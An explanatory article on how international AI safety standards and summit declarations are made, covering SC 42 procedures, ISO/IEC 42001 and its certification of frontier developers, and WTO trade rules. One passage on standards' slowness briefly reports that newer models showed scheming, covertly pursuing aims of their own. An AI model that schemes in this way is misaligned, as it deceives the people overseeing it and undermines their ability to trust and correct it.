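# Standards bodies and government summits in setting international AI safety rules

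## How standards and summit declarations are made, and what force each has

A company that releases an AI model usually offers it in many countries, and each may ask for different evidence that the model is safe. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks. California requires large developers to publish the safety framework they follow. China requires providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. A developer may end up preparing three sets of evidence about one model, and a government may be unable to compare another country's test results with its own.

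Companies' own rules do not close the gap. Several developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will test such models and what they will do if one proves dangerous. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reviewed criticism of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's early frameworks. He concluded that the thresholds for dangerous capability were loose and that the frameworks differed too much for an outsider to compare them.

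Standards bodies and government summits both try to produce common international requirements. Standards bodies write technical documents through committees and ballots. At summits, governments endorse declarations and sometimes collect promises from companies. Neither can order a developer to do anything, so the effect of a text depends largely on whether someone else, such as a legislature, customer or auditor, uses it afterwards. One practical test of a text is to ask what it would make a developer do differently before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and who would notice if the developer didn't do it.

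### The standards bodies and their members

Three organisations publish most formal international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental organisation with 170 members, each the national standards body of its country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a similar structure, covers electrical and electronic technology, and brings together close to 170 countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose 194 member states are joined by more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. These membership figures come from ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

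National standards bodies each have one vote, though they are quite different kinds of organization. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit, Britain's BSI is a company with a royal charter, and China's Standardization Administration is part of the government.

ISO and IEC share their work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes the AI standards. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Those members must adopt every European standard as a national one and withdraw any conflicting national standard, whereas ISO members need not adopt ISO standards. The European committee for AI, JTC 21, writes the standards that support the AI Act. It dates from 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according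 to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members, which must vote and contribute to the work, and 16 observers, which may comment and attend meetings. By the mid-2020s there were about 39 participating members and 25 observers. The United States runs the secretariat through ANSI, and an American, Wael Diab, is chair until the end of 2027. ISO and IEC require the secretariat and the chair to set aside any national position, and the chair has no vote. Both still have influence because the secretariat circulates the drafts and the chair decides when the members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the committee's officers, and the leaders of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. The only officer from Africa came from South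 Africa, and none came from Latin America.

Companies have no seat of their own. An engineer at an AI developer takes part through a national standards body, which appoints her to a working group as an expert. She acts in a personal capacity and does not formally represent her country or employer, though nobody expects her to ignore her employer's interests. International non-profits can join as liaison organisations, which can comment but not vote. Those in the most active category can also appoint experts and propose new standards. ISO lists 26 organisations in that category for SC 42, including the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI.

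### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC develop standards under a rulebook called the Directives. Under the edition in force since 5 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026), a standard goes through six stages. Subjects that are not yet mature can first go through an optional preliminary stage of up to 24 months.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 |
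| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | Members comment, and the chair judges whether there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national standards bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national standards bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

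A proposal needs approval from two thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the members in favour must also name experts to do the work. A handful of countries can therefore write the first draft of an international standard if most of the others do not object.

Members are supposed to settle their disagreements at the committee stage. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned, not unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail. The objector can appeal. Nobody can make technical changes during the later approval ballot, and a country that first takes an interest at that point can only vote yes, vote no or abstain.

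With one committee draft and no repeats, the ballots and the comment period alone take 38 weeks. Chairs can shorten this by skipping the committee stage, or by skipping the approval ballot when the enquiry produces no technical changes. Drafting and answering comments take most of the total time, since committees have to respond to every comment.

Until October 2026, SC 42 worked under ISO/IEC (2024), which put every new project on a track of 18, 24 or 36 months to publication. The draft had to be ready for the enquiry ballot 12 months before the publication deadline, so a group on the fastest track had six months to write it and agree on it. A project could get one extension of up to nine months. ISO (2026) told its members that a "single, stricter timeline" would replace the tracks. Projects would have 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one extension of up to 12 months, and would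 be cancelled automatically after that. The limit itself does not seem stricter for SC 42, because the old rules allowed at most 45 months from start to publication, while the new ones allow up to 48 months just to reach the approval stage, with the last ballot and publication still to come.

Even the fastest of the old tracks was slow compared with the technology. Pistillo gives the example of OpenAI, which published its framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest public model. By January 2025, thirteen months later, its newer models had shown capabilities that the framework did not cover, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. ISO and IEC have quicker products. A committee can publish a technical specification after an eight-week ballot with two thirds in favour, or a "publicly available specification" with a simple majority. A publicly available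 specification lapses after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Both types can contain requirements too, but fewer countries have agreed to them.

### The ballot rule

A draft passes the enquiry ballot, and later the approval ballot, if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The second condition covers more votes because every national standards body may vote, including those that took no part in the committee.

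When only participating members vote, a draft needs three quarters of their votes to pass. If 36 members vote and the result is 24 to 12, the draft meets the two-thirds requirement for votes in favour, but it fails because one third voted against and the limit is one quarter. It would have needed a result of 27 to 9.

The two-thirds condition starts to matter when non-participating countries also vote, because it stops them from carrying a draft that more than a third of participating members oppose. Suppose 24 participating members split 15 to 9 in favour and 12 other countries all vote in favour. Only 9 of the 36 votes are negative, exactly a quarter, which is allowed, but support among participating members is 62.5%, so the draft again fails.

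Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted, which can decide the result. If 24 countries vote for a draft and 12 vote against it, but four of the opponents give no technical reason, only eight of the 32 valid votes are negative. That is exactly a quarter, so the draft passes. A country that objects to a standard on political or ethical grounds therefore has to state its objection in technical terms. This seems harmless for a standard on screw threads, but when a standard covers how much risk from an AI system is acceptable, it leaves out part of what people disagree about.

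### Approval at the ITU

Standards bodies follow broadly the same steps, which the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* summarizes as six stages, but they differ in who makes the final decision. Governments make it at the ITU.

The ITU calls its standards Recommendations and has two ways of approving them. Most technical texts go through the "alternative" process. A study group, the ITU's equivalent of a committee, consents to a finished draft, and member states and member companies then have four weeks to comment, a period known as the last call. If nobody sends a substantive comment, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a vote. Otherwise, the group revises the text and either opens an additional three-week review or takes it to its next meeting. As a last resort, the text passes at that meeting unless more than one of the states present objects.

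ITU texts with regulatory or policy implications go through the "traditional" approval process. The ITU consults its member states for about three months, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group consider approval. A single state can still block the text at the study group's meeting.

ISO's rule lets a large majority override a minority of up to a quarter. The ITU's traditional process gives every government present a veto, which makes controversial texts harder to pass but also makes it harder for a government to disown those that do. The two bodies' speeds are difficult to compare. An uncontested text can pass through the ITU's alternative process in a couple of months, but that period starts when the draft is finished, while ISO's 36 months include the writing.

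### How a summit declaration is made

There is no set procedure for writing a summit declaration. The host government's officials write a draft, usually after consulting a few important partners, and send it to the invited governments. Their officials reply with changes, and the text goes back and forth for some months. The host decides how many rounds there are, who sees the drafts and when to stop. Britain announced the first AI safety summit in June 2023 and published the resulting Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, less than five months later, which is faster than ISO could produce a standard.

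Governments do not vote on a summit declaration. Each one either lets the host list it as a supporter or declines, as the United States and Britain did at the Paris summit in February 2025. A host that wants a particular country on the list has to soften whatever that country dislikes or go without its name, and the more names the host wants, the more general the text tends to become. Companies and campaigners lobby throughout, but they have no right to see a draft, and officials do not have to answer their comments.

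Governments do not intend a summit declaration to be legally binding, so it is not a treaty, parliaments do not ratify it and no court can enforce it. Usually nobody is responsible for maintaining it either. An ISO committee must review the first edition of a standard within five years and then confirm, revise or withdraw it, but the next summit's host can draft a new declaration without revisiting the last one.

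In December 2025, the standards bodies ISO, IEC and ITU issued a summit declaration of their own, the joint Seoul Statement on AI. Their summit had more than 300 participants from 65 countries. (Governments had held a separate AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.) The statement contains four commitments, including one to deepen understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other. ISO announced the commitments without a deadline or measure of success for any of them.

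### How a voluntary text gains force

A standard has the most force when a law refers to it. A legislature can require compliance with a named standard, or it can keep the legal duty general and let a regulator accept the standard as evidence that a company has met it. World Trade Organization rules also press governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist. A government can also make a standard a condition of its own purchases, which binds only the firms that want the business. Private buyers do the same by contract, and can sue a supplier for breach if it ignores the standard. If an accident leads to a lawsuit, a court may use a well-known standard to decide what a careful company would have done.

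Each of these routes needs a text precise enough that two readers would agree on whether a company had met it. To provide this for frontier AI, Pistillo proposes that a standards body such as ISO, IEC or the American agency NIST publish an agreed list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Companies could then cite the list in their frameworks, and legislators could cite it in law. But experts would have to agree on what those skills are while the models keep changing, and a list that took three years to write might miss the ones that matter.

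Declarations are rarely precise enough to cite, so they rely mostly on reputation. A journalist or a rival government can point out that a signatory has not done what it endorsed, but this works only if the promise was specific. The ideas in a declaration can still reappear in later documents. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks, and Pistillo notes that by the end of that year the same core elements had appeared in a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

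Certification is the route most specific to standards. ISO writes standards but does not certify firms itself. A firm that wants a certificate hires an outside auditor, called a certification body, to examine it against the standard. If satisfied, the auditor issues a certificate, normally for three years with annual check-up audits in between. An accreditation body, usually one per country, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also assess one another and sign agreements to recognise each other's work, which gives a buyer in Madrid reason to trust a certificate issued in Seoul.

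Each link in the certification chain has its own standard. In 2022, SC 42 agreed to ballot a proposal for requirements on the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and ISO and IEC published the resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025. A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes and does not set performance levels for its products. An auditor who certifies an AI developer against one checks that the firm has a procedure for assessing risk and follows it, but does not test the model. The firm also chooses and pays its auditor. This is a known weakness because auditors can compete by being lenient, and accreditation is the main safeguard. In most countries, auditors can sell certificates without accreditation, so a careful buyer checks both the auditor and the accreditation body named on the certificate.

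### Three sources of legitimacy

People may have reason to accept a rule even if they had no part in making it. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in the European Union: input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of those a rule affects, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In a 2013 article in *Political Studies*, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between participation and results is open, accountable and competent. Schmidt argued that good results can make up for limited participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that a good process adds little legitimacy, while a corrupt or secretive one damages the other two kinds.

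ISO's claim to broad participation rests on giving each country one vote. Five African countries (Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) have been participating members of SC 42, with the same vote as the United States or China. Sending experts to working groups for three years costs far more than voting, though. SC 42's parent committee has a narrower membership. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members for its May plenary in São Paulo, of which two, Nigeria and South Africa, were African. ISO and IEC also rely on each national standards body to consult all interested parties in its country, and outsiders can hardly tell how well it does so. Summits represent people more directly because elected governments sign the declarations, but the host chooses whom to invite.

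For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European firms about international product standards and found the Europeans more influential. They attributed this to the fit between national and international institutions. A European country typically has a single standards hierarchy, through which firms learn of proposals early and the country presents one position internationally, whereas the United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations. Timing mattered a great deal, because firms that heard late found the main choices already made. ISO's ban on technical changes at the approval stage fits that finding well. SC 42 fits the European advantage less clearly, since it has had an American secretariat and chair from the start.

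ISO and IEC have written rules, an appeals procedure and a duty to answer comments, while summits have none of these. Neither process is fully open to the public. SC 42's working documents sit behind a login, and ISO and IEC hold the copyright in the finished standards and sell them. In 2023 the committee backed a request to make its standard on AI terminology free, which suggests that members saw the price as an obstacle. Anyone can read a summit declaration for free, but the drafts that would show who weakened which sentence usually stay private.

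Output is the hardest of the three to judge for AI safety. Engineers can judge a standard for plugs or crash helmets by counting fires or head injuries before and after it is introduced. Nobody has a comparable count for the release of dangerous models. The harm a rule aims to prevent may be rare and very large, so several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the rule had worked.

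## ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for organisations that develop, sell or use AI, and several frontier AI developers are certified under it. It requires a working procedure for finding and treating risks, but each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable.

### From 2020 to publication

SC 42 seems to have started the project in August 2020. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) gives 26 August 2023 as the due date, and ISO's slowest track at the time allowed 36 months. The committee published the standard nearly four months late, on 18 December 2023, so the work probably took about 40 months.

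ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during that time, yet none of the standard's 38 controls is specific to general-purpose models. This has dated the standard less than one might expect, because the duty to assess the risks of whatever one is building applies to a model from 2026 as well as to one from 2020. Controls that named particular capabilities or tests would have needed rewriting with each generation of models.

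Several countries have since adopted the same text as a national standard. India did so without changes in July 2024, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The text is also now a European standard, and the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), appeared in May 2026. These adoptions do not require any company to follow the standard, and following it does not by itself satisfy the EU AI Act. JTC 21 took on a separate quality management standard for the Act.

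### What the standard requires

ISO gives all its management system standards the same clause numbers and headings, with the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can therefore extend its existing policies, internal audits and reviews to AI.

Under clause 4, the company decides what its AI management system will cover, which can be the whole business or a single product. Clause 5 requires top management to issue an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide the necessary resources. If the system covers only part of the company, "top management" means the people who run that part, so a cloud division can meet the leadership requirements without involving the chief executive.

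Clause 6, on planning, matters most for safety. The company must:

1. set criteria that help it separate acceptable from unacceptable risks;
2. assess what each risk could do to the company, to individuals and to society, and how likely it is;
3. compare the results with its criteria;
4. choose how to treat the risks and which controls it needs;
5. get the managers it has designated to approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

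The company also needs a process for assessing how its AI systems affect people and societies, covering both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must document the result but can decide who else sees it.

Clause 7 covers staff competence, communication and record-keeping. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans, and to repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and periodic reviews by top management. Clause 10 requires a company that finds it has broken a requirement to correct the problem and consider whether it needs to remove the cause.

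Annex A lists the 38 controls in nine groups. The controls include a channel for reporting concerns, records of where training data came from, event logs for systems in use, and a plan for telling users about incidents. Annex B gives guidance on each control. The reporting channel, for example, should offer confidentiality or anonymity and protect people from reprisals.

A company doesn't have to apply all 38 controls. It works out which ones it needs to address its risks, checks its list against Annex A for omissions, and then writes a statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A firm that only uses other companies' models could plausibly leave out the control on preparing training data, but one that trains its own models would struggle to justify doing so. The company must also consider the guidance in Annex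 B, which contains much of the useful detail, but it doesn't have to record or justify which parts it follows.

### Why no fixed limit on risk is needed

Two developers can both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 while setting different limits on the same risk. Suppose each estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that releasing its model will lead to a mass-casualty attack within a year. The developer that has set its limit at 1 in 100,000 has to add safeguards or hold the model back, while the one that has set its limit at 1 in 1,000 can release it.

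If the first developer released its model anyway, an auditor could fault it for breaking its own rule, but could not fault the second developer on that ground. Strict criteria thus give an auditor more to object to, which gives companies an incentive to set looser ones. The first developer could also relax its limit before the release, since clause 6.3 requires only that it make changes to the management system in a planned manner. The standard also does not require risk criteria to be quantitative.

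Law can set limits from outside the standard. A company's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so its management system would have to incorporate a statutory ban on releasing certain models. Where no such law exists, it is fair to say, as Google Cloud does on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page for customers, that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

A performance requirement, by contrast, fixes the result. The World Health Organization's guideline value for arsenic in drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory can check a sample against it without knowing how the waterworks is run. An equivalent for frontier AI would need an agreed way to measure, say, how much a model helps a novice to make a biological weapon, and an agreed maximum. Pistillo's proposed list of precursory capabilities would help with the measurement. Setting the maximum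 is as much a political decision as a technical one, and committees of engineers have some reason to avoid it.

### How one developer got its certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, conducted the audit. Anthropic listed policies, testing and monitoring, transparency measures and assigned responsibilities as key elements of its system, but the announcement did not describe the audit.

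The general procedure is well established, because another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, governs audits of all management systems. In the first stage the auditor reads documents to see whether the company is ready. For an AI developer these would include:

- the scope of the system and the AI policy;
- the risk criteria and the results of risk and impact assessments;
- the statement of applicability and the approved treatment plan;
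- evidence of staff competence;
- the results of internal audits and management reviews.

In the second stage, the auditor uses interviews and samples of records to check whether people do what the documents describe. An auditor might pick one recent model and ask for its impact assessment, test plan, test results and the name of the person who approved the release. A report from a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) would count as evidence that the company carried out the test it had planned, but the auditor would not normally repeat the test.

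An organization must correct serious failings before the auditor can issue a certificate, but a credible plan to fix minor ones is usually enough. An auditor's ability to judge the substance of a biological risk assessment depends on their expertise. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for these auditors, came out only in July 2025, six months after Anthropic's certificate.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system within its stated scope, not the AI models themselves. EY CertifyPoint states a similar limit on a certificate it issued to Google under ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Because the assessment relies on samples, the auditor declines to give "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company, and it adds that the certificate gives no immunity from legal obligations. ISO/IEC 42001 audits are of the same type, so the caveat applies equally to AI.

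### Which frontier developers hold certificates

Google Cloud was certified on 18 December 2024, exactly a year after the standard was published (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Google had begun preparing by late 2023, when Coalfire, a security consultancy, assessed its Vertex AI platform. Google Cloud now lists its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app as certified. The list does not name Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

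Microsoft has obtained separate certificates for different products. According to Microsoft (2025), in a post last updated that March, the auditor Mastermind certified Microsoft 365 Copilot and its business chat service. Another certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, the catalogue through which Microsoft sells access to AI models. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* notes that the catalogue includes OpenAI's models. That certificate concerns how Microsoft manages the service and presumably reveals little about how OpenAI trained the models or decided to release them.

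IBM obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the management system behind its openly published Granite models. Gauthier and Leist present this as a first for an open-source developer in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Granite is not usually counted among frontier models, but the case shows that a developer can have its management certified for models it gives away and cannot recall.

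OpenAI's certification status is less clear. Its *Security & privacy* page shows an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge next to a description of a management system covering the company's consumer and business products and models, but gives no date or auditor. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists audits for information security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001, and its *Trust Portal* also omits the standard from its list of the company's ISO certificates. There may be an innocent explanation, such as different teams updating the pages at different times. A customer could ask OpenAI for the certificate or look for it in IAF CertSearch, the public database where Google's is available.

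A reference to the standard is much weaker than a certificate, because any company can refer to a standard without being audited. For example, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) mentions ISO/IEC 42001 together with NIST's risk management framework and practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Most of these certificates cover products that businesses buy. This makes commercial sense because corporate customers ask for them in procurement, but the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk may be made in a research division. Anthropic and OpenAI describe broader systems, though the wording on the certificate still determines whether the auditor looks at models that only the company's staff can use.

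### Before releasing a dangerous model

Suppose a certified developer is about to release a model that falls within the certificate's scope and could help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a model is surely a significant change, so the developer must carry out a new risk assessment. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, and in 2026 it could hardly argue that biological misuse was unforeseeable. It then has to compare the risk with its own criteria, choose safeguards and have a manager accept the remaining risk.

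A control in Annex A also requires the developer to write a deployment plan and make sure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment. Under the guidance in Annex B, these might be tests to pass, performance figures to reach and approvals to obtain, but the developer decides their content. If the system fails the developer's own evaluation criteria, the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition is that the developer should reconsider or manage the deficiencies, and it can reconsider the performance requirements themselves.

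The standard does not require a developer to run a particular test for biological capabilities, tell a government, publish the results or delay the release. It does require a risk assessment, but a developer that carefully assessed the risk and found it high would still comply if a manager accepted that risk under permissive criteria.

Internal auditors might notice a skipped assessment, or an employee might report it through the reporting channel. The outside auditor visits once a year, possibly months after the release, and checks only samples. An auditor who found the gap would ask for a correction and could eventually suspend or withdraw the certificate. The public might never learn why, since audit reports are normally confidential. Microsoft, however, lets customers read the audit report on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

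### SC 42's other standards and current projects

Several other SC 42 documents give more detail on parts of this process. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments. Because both are only guidance, a company cannot be certified against either. Together with the auditing standard ISO/IEC 42006, they make ISO/IEC 42001 easier to apply consistently, but they do not make it stricter.

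The committee's work on testing is more technical. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of classifiers, such as a program that labels scans as healthy or diseased. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, covers how far people can control automated AI systems. A joint group with JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee works on testing AI systems in general. Measurement standards are useful even without a pass mark, because a legislature that wants to set one needs a method that different laboratories can repeat. But measuring how often a classifier is wrong is far easier than measuring whether a model gives meaningful help to a would-be attacker.

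ISO describes a newer SC 42 project as guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001, including the skills that people who work on AI management systems need. The project is at stage 20.00, meaning the committee has registered it and drafting is still to come. The guidance should help smaller companies and might make audits more uniform, but it will not set a risk limit.

Demand for firmer standards is most visible for AI agents, which plan and take actions with little supervision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes insurers and AI researchers, calls for prescriptive standards for agents and accreditation programmes for the people who audit them. Its model is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity. The paper also reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete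 alone is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued for the 36 months that ISO now gives a project to reach its approval stage, the length would double nine times, to about 500 times what it was when drafting began. A detailed standard for agents would therefore probably need a faster route than a full international standard.

### What a certificate is worth

Critics of management system certificates argue that they reward paperwork. A company can pass by keeping good records of poor decisions, and customers may take the certificate as proof that the product is safe. In *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, Sankaran (2025) compares ISO's AI standards with rules in the European Union, Colorado and China, concludes that voluntary standards are weakly enforced, and recommends mandatory risk audits. The paper compares texts and draws heavily on guidance documents about bias and ethics,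 so it gives only indirect evidence about what certification does inside a company.

Defenders of the standard can reply that developers need management processes in place before anyone can enforce a stricter rule. If a legislature banned the release of models above some level of danger, a certified developer would already have a risk assessment, a named person who approves releases and an auditor who knows where the records are, and would need to change only one criterion. If a developer had none of this, a regulator would first have to find out who decided what. Developers could also make the change themselves by adopting the thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks as their risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. An outside auditor could then check whether they had kept to those thresholds. Anthropic says that its certification builds on its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy,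 but does not say that Schellman audited the company against the policy's thresholds.

The reply seems right about the records, but it is weaker as a defence of certificates as they stand. Its benefits arrive only if somebody later sets the limit, and a certificate that already satisfies customers may reduce the pressure to do so. Trout and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having insurers consider which standards a customer has been audited against and also use performance test results to set the price. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a stronger reason than a certification body to care whether the procedures work. But insurers also stand to gain from a new market, and the largest catastrophes may exceed what they can cover.

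It would be difficult to establish whether certification makes AI developers safer. Catastrophes are rare, only a handful of frontier developers hold certificates, and the earliest of these were issued in late 2024. The more careful companies may also have applied first, so a good record among them would not prove that certification had caused it. Researchers could more easily study intermediate results, such as whether developers delay releases or add safeguards more often after certification than before.

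## How international AI standards enter national law and trade rules

Governments can write ISO/IEC 42001 into their own laws, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives them a further reason to use international standards. This treaty binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and is meant to stop countries from using product rules to keep out imports, for example by requiring a test that only domestic firms can easily pass.

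### What the treaty asks of governments

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a "technical regulation" as a mandatory rule about a product's characteristics or how producers make it. A standard can cover the same things but is voluntary. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis if the standard exists or is nearly finished. It may depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems.

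Under Article 2.5 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, WTO members must presume that a regulation does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows international standards and serves an objective listed in the agreement. A challenger can rebut this presumption with evidence. The listed objectives include national security, preventing deception, and protecting health, safety and the environment. A rule against releasing models that help people make biological weapons would easily qualify. A rule against biased hiring software might be just as legitimate, but fairness is not on the list, so the presumption might not apply even if the rule follows an international standard on bias.

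If a draft rule could significantly affect trade and either departs from an international standard or covers something for which no standard exists, the government must notify other WTO members and consider their comments. In an emergency, it can adopt the rule first and notify them afterwards. The treaty also covers rules made below the national level. The United States government must take whatever reasonable measures it can to make the states comply, and it is responsible to other WTO members if they don't.

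### Which bodies can write an international standard

The treaty does not name the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it agreed on six principles for developing international standards:

- **Transparency:** anyone interested can find out what the body is working on and has time to comment.
- **Openness:** the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join on equal terms.
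- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour particular suppliers or countries, and it seeks agreement.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** the standards meet real regulatory and market needs without distorting competition.
- **Coherence:** the body avoids duplicating or contradicting other international standards.
- **Development:** the body helps developing countries to take part.

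Weiss (2016) interprets the principles to mean that whether a standard is international depends on the process used to develop it, regardless of which body issued it. He was writing for ASTM International, an American standards organisation that benefits from this interpretation because it has no national delegations but wants its standards to count as international. The United States government has long taken the same view, while the EU has preferred to reserve international status for standards from bodies such as ISO, IEC and the ITU.

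The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, relied on the openness principle in 2012 when it held that a dolphin-safe labelling scheme for tuna was not an international standard because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. Standards from an association of leading AI developers that chose its own members would probably fail to qualify for the same reason. ISO and IEC standards should qualify without much difficulty, despite unequal participation in the working groups that write them.

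### How a food standard overturned an EU rule

The WTO dispute EC–Sardines is the clearest example of a country using a voluntary standard to defeat a law. In 1989 the European Communities, now the EU, reserved the name "sardines" on preserved fish for *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly around Europe. The rule kept Peru from using the name for *Sardinops sagax*, a related Pacific species.

In 1978, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations food standards body, adopted a standard for canned sardines that covered 21 species. Only the European species could be sold simply as "sardines". Producers could sell the other 20 as "X sardines", where X was a country, a region or the name of the species. No country had to adopt the standard, but Peru relied on it when it opened a WTO case in March 2001. According to *Trade Description of Sardines*, the US Trade Representative's summary of the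 case, a panel ruled for Peru in May 2002 and the Appellate Body upheld the result that September.

The EU argued that governments had to use international standards only when drafting a regulation, and that its own regulation predated the treaty. In *European Communities* (2002), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument because Article 2.4 applies to any technical regulation still in force. A country that legislates on AI before a relevant standard exists may therefore have to revisit its law once ISO publishes one.

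The EU also argued that only standards adopted by consensus counted. The judges noted that ISO and IEC's definition of a standard requires consensus but the treaty's definition does not, and they concluded that the negotiators had left the requirement out deliberately. A government could therefore vote against an AI standard at ISO, lose, and later face a complaint that its law contradicts that standard. The EU also objected that few countries had approved the sardine standard, according to the trade publication Just Food, but this argument failed too.

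The WTO judges then considered what it means to use a standard "as a basis". They declined to define the phrase fully, but held that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts. The EU argued that it had followed the part of the standard that reserved the plain name for the European fish. The judges answered that a government must use all the relevant parts. They also rejected the claim that the regulation did not concern other species, comparing it to a claim that a minimum driving age of 16 does not concern people under 16.

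That left the exception for ineffective or inappropriate standards. The EU argued that European consumers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*, so a label such as "Peruvian sardines" would mislead them. The panel accepted that this would justify departing from the standard if true. But after looking at dictionaries, national regulations and a letter from a British consumer group, it found that the claim did not hold for most member states. The Appellate Body agreed with the result but held that the panel should have required Peru to prove the standard effective and appropriate, instead of requiring the EU to prove the opposite.

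The EU's amended rule took effect on 1 July 2003, according to ECOLEX's *Commission Regulation (EC) No. 1181/2003* (2003). Producers could now sell the other species as "sardines" together with the scientific name. The standard allowed this option, though it was less appealing to shoppers than "Peruvian sardines". Peru and the EU announced a settlement later that month, 28 months after Peru opened the case.

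Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to standards, which the treaty defines as documents that a recognised body has approved and that provide rules, guidelines or characteristics for products. Summit declarations do not meet this definition, so the other signatories cannot bring a WTO case against a government for ignoring the Bletchley Declaration.

### Why AI is a harder case

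The treaty covers goods, but much of the AI industry sells online services. Software inside a car, toy or medical scanner is part of a good, so national rules for it fall under the treaty. A chatbot used through a browser looks more like a service. The WTO's separate agreement on services has no equivalent of Article 2.4. It only requires members to take account of the international standards a country applies when judging whether that country's technical rules are needlessly burdensome. The status of downloadable model weights is unclear because WTO members have never settled whether software delivered electronically is a good or a service. Since the most capable models reach most customers online, the treaty may apply least to the products with the greatest potential for catastrophic harm.

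It is also doubtful that Article 2.4 applies to ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard covers how an organisation manages AI, while the treaty covers products and the processes for making them. Even if it does apply, few national laws would contradict the standard. It sets no limit on risk, so a country that banned models above a certain level of danger would be adding a rule where the standard has none. Peru, by contrast, could win its case because the Codex standard allowed a specific label that the EU prohibited.

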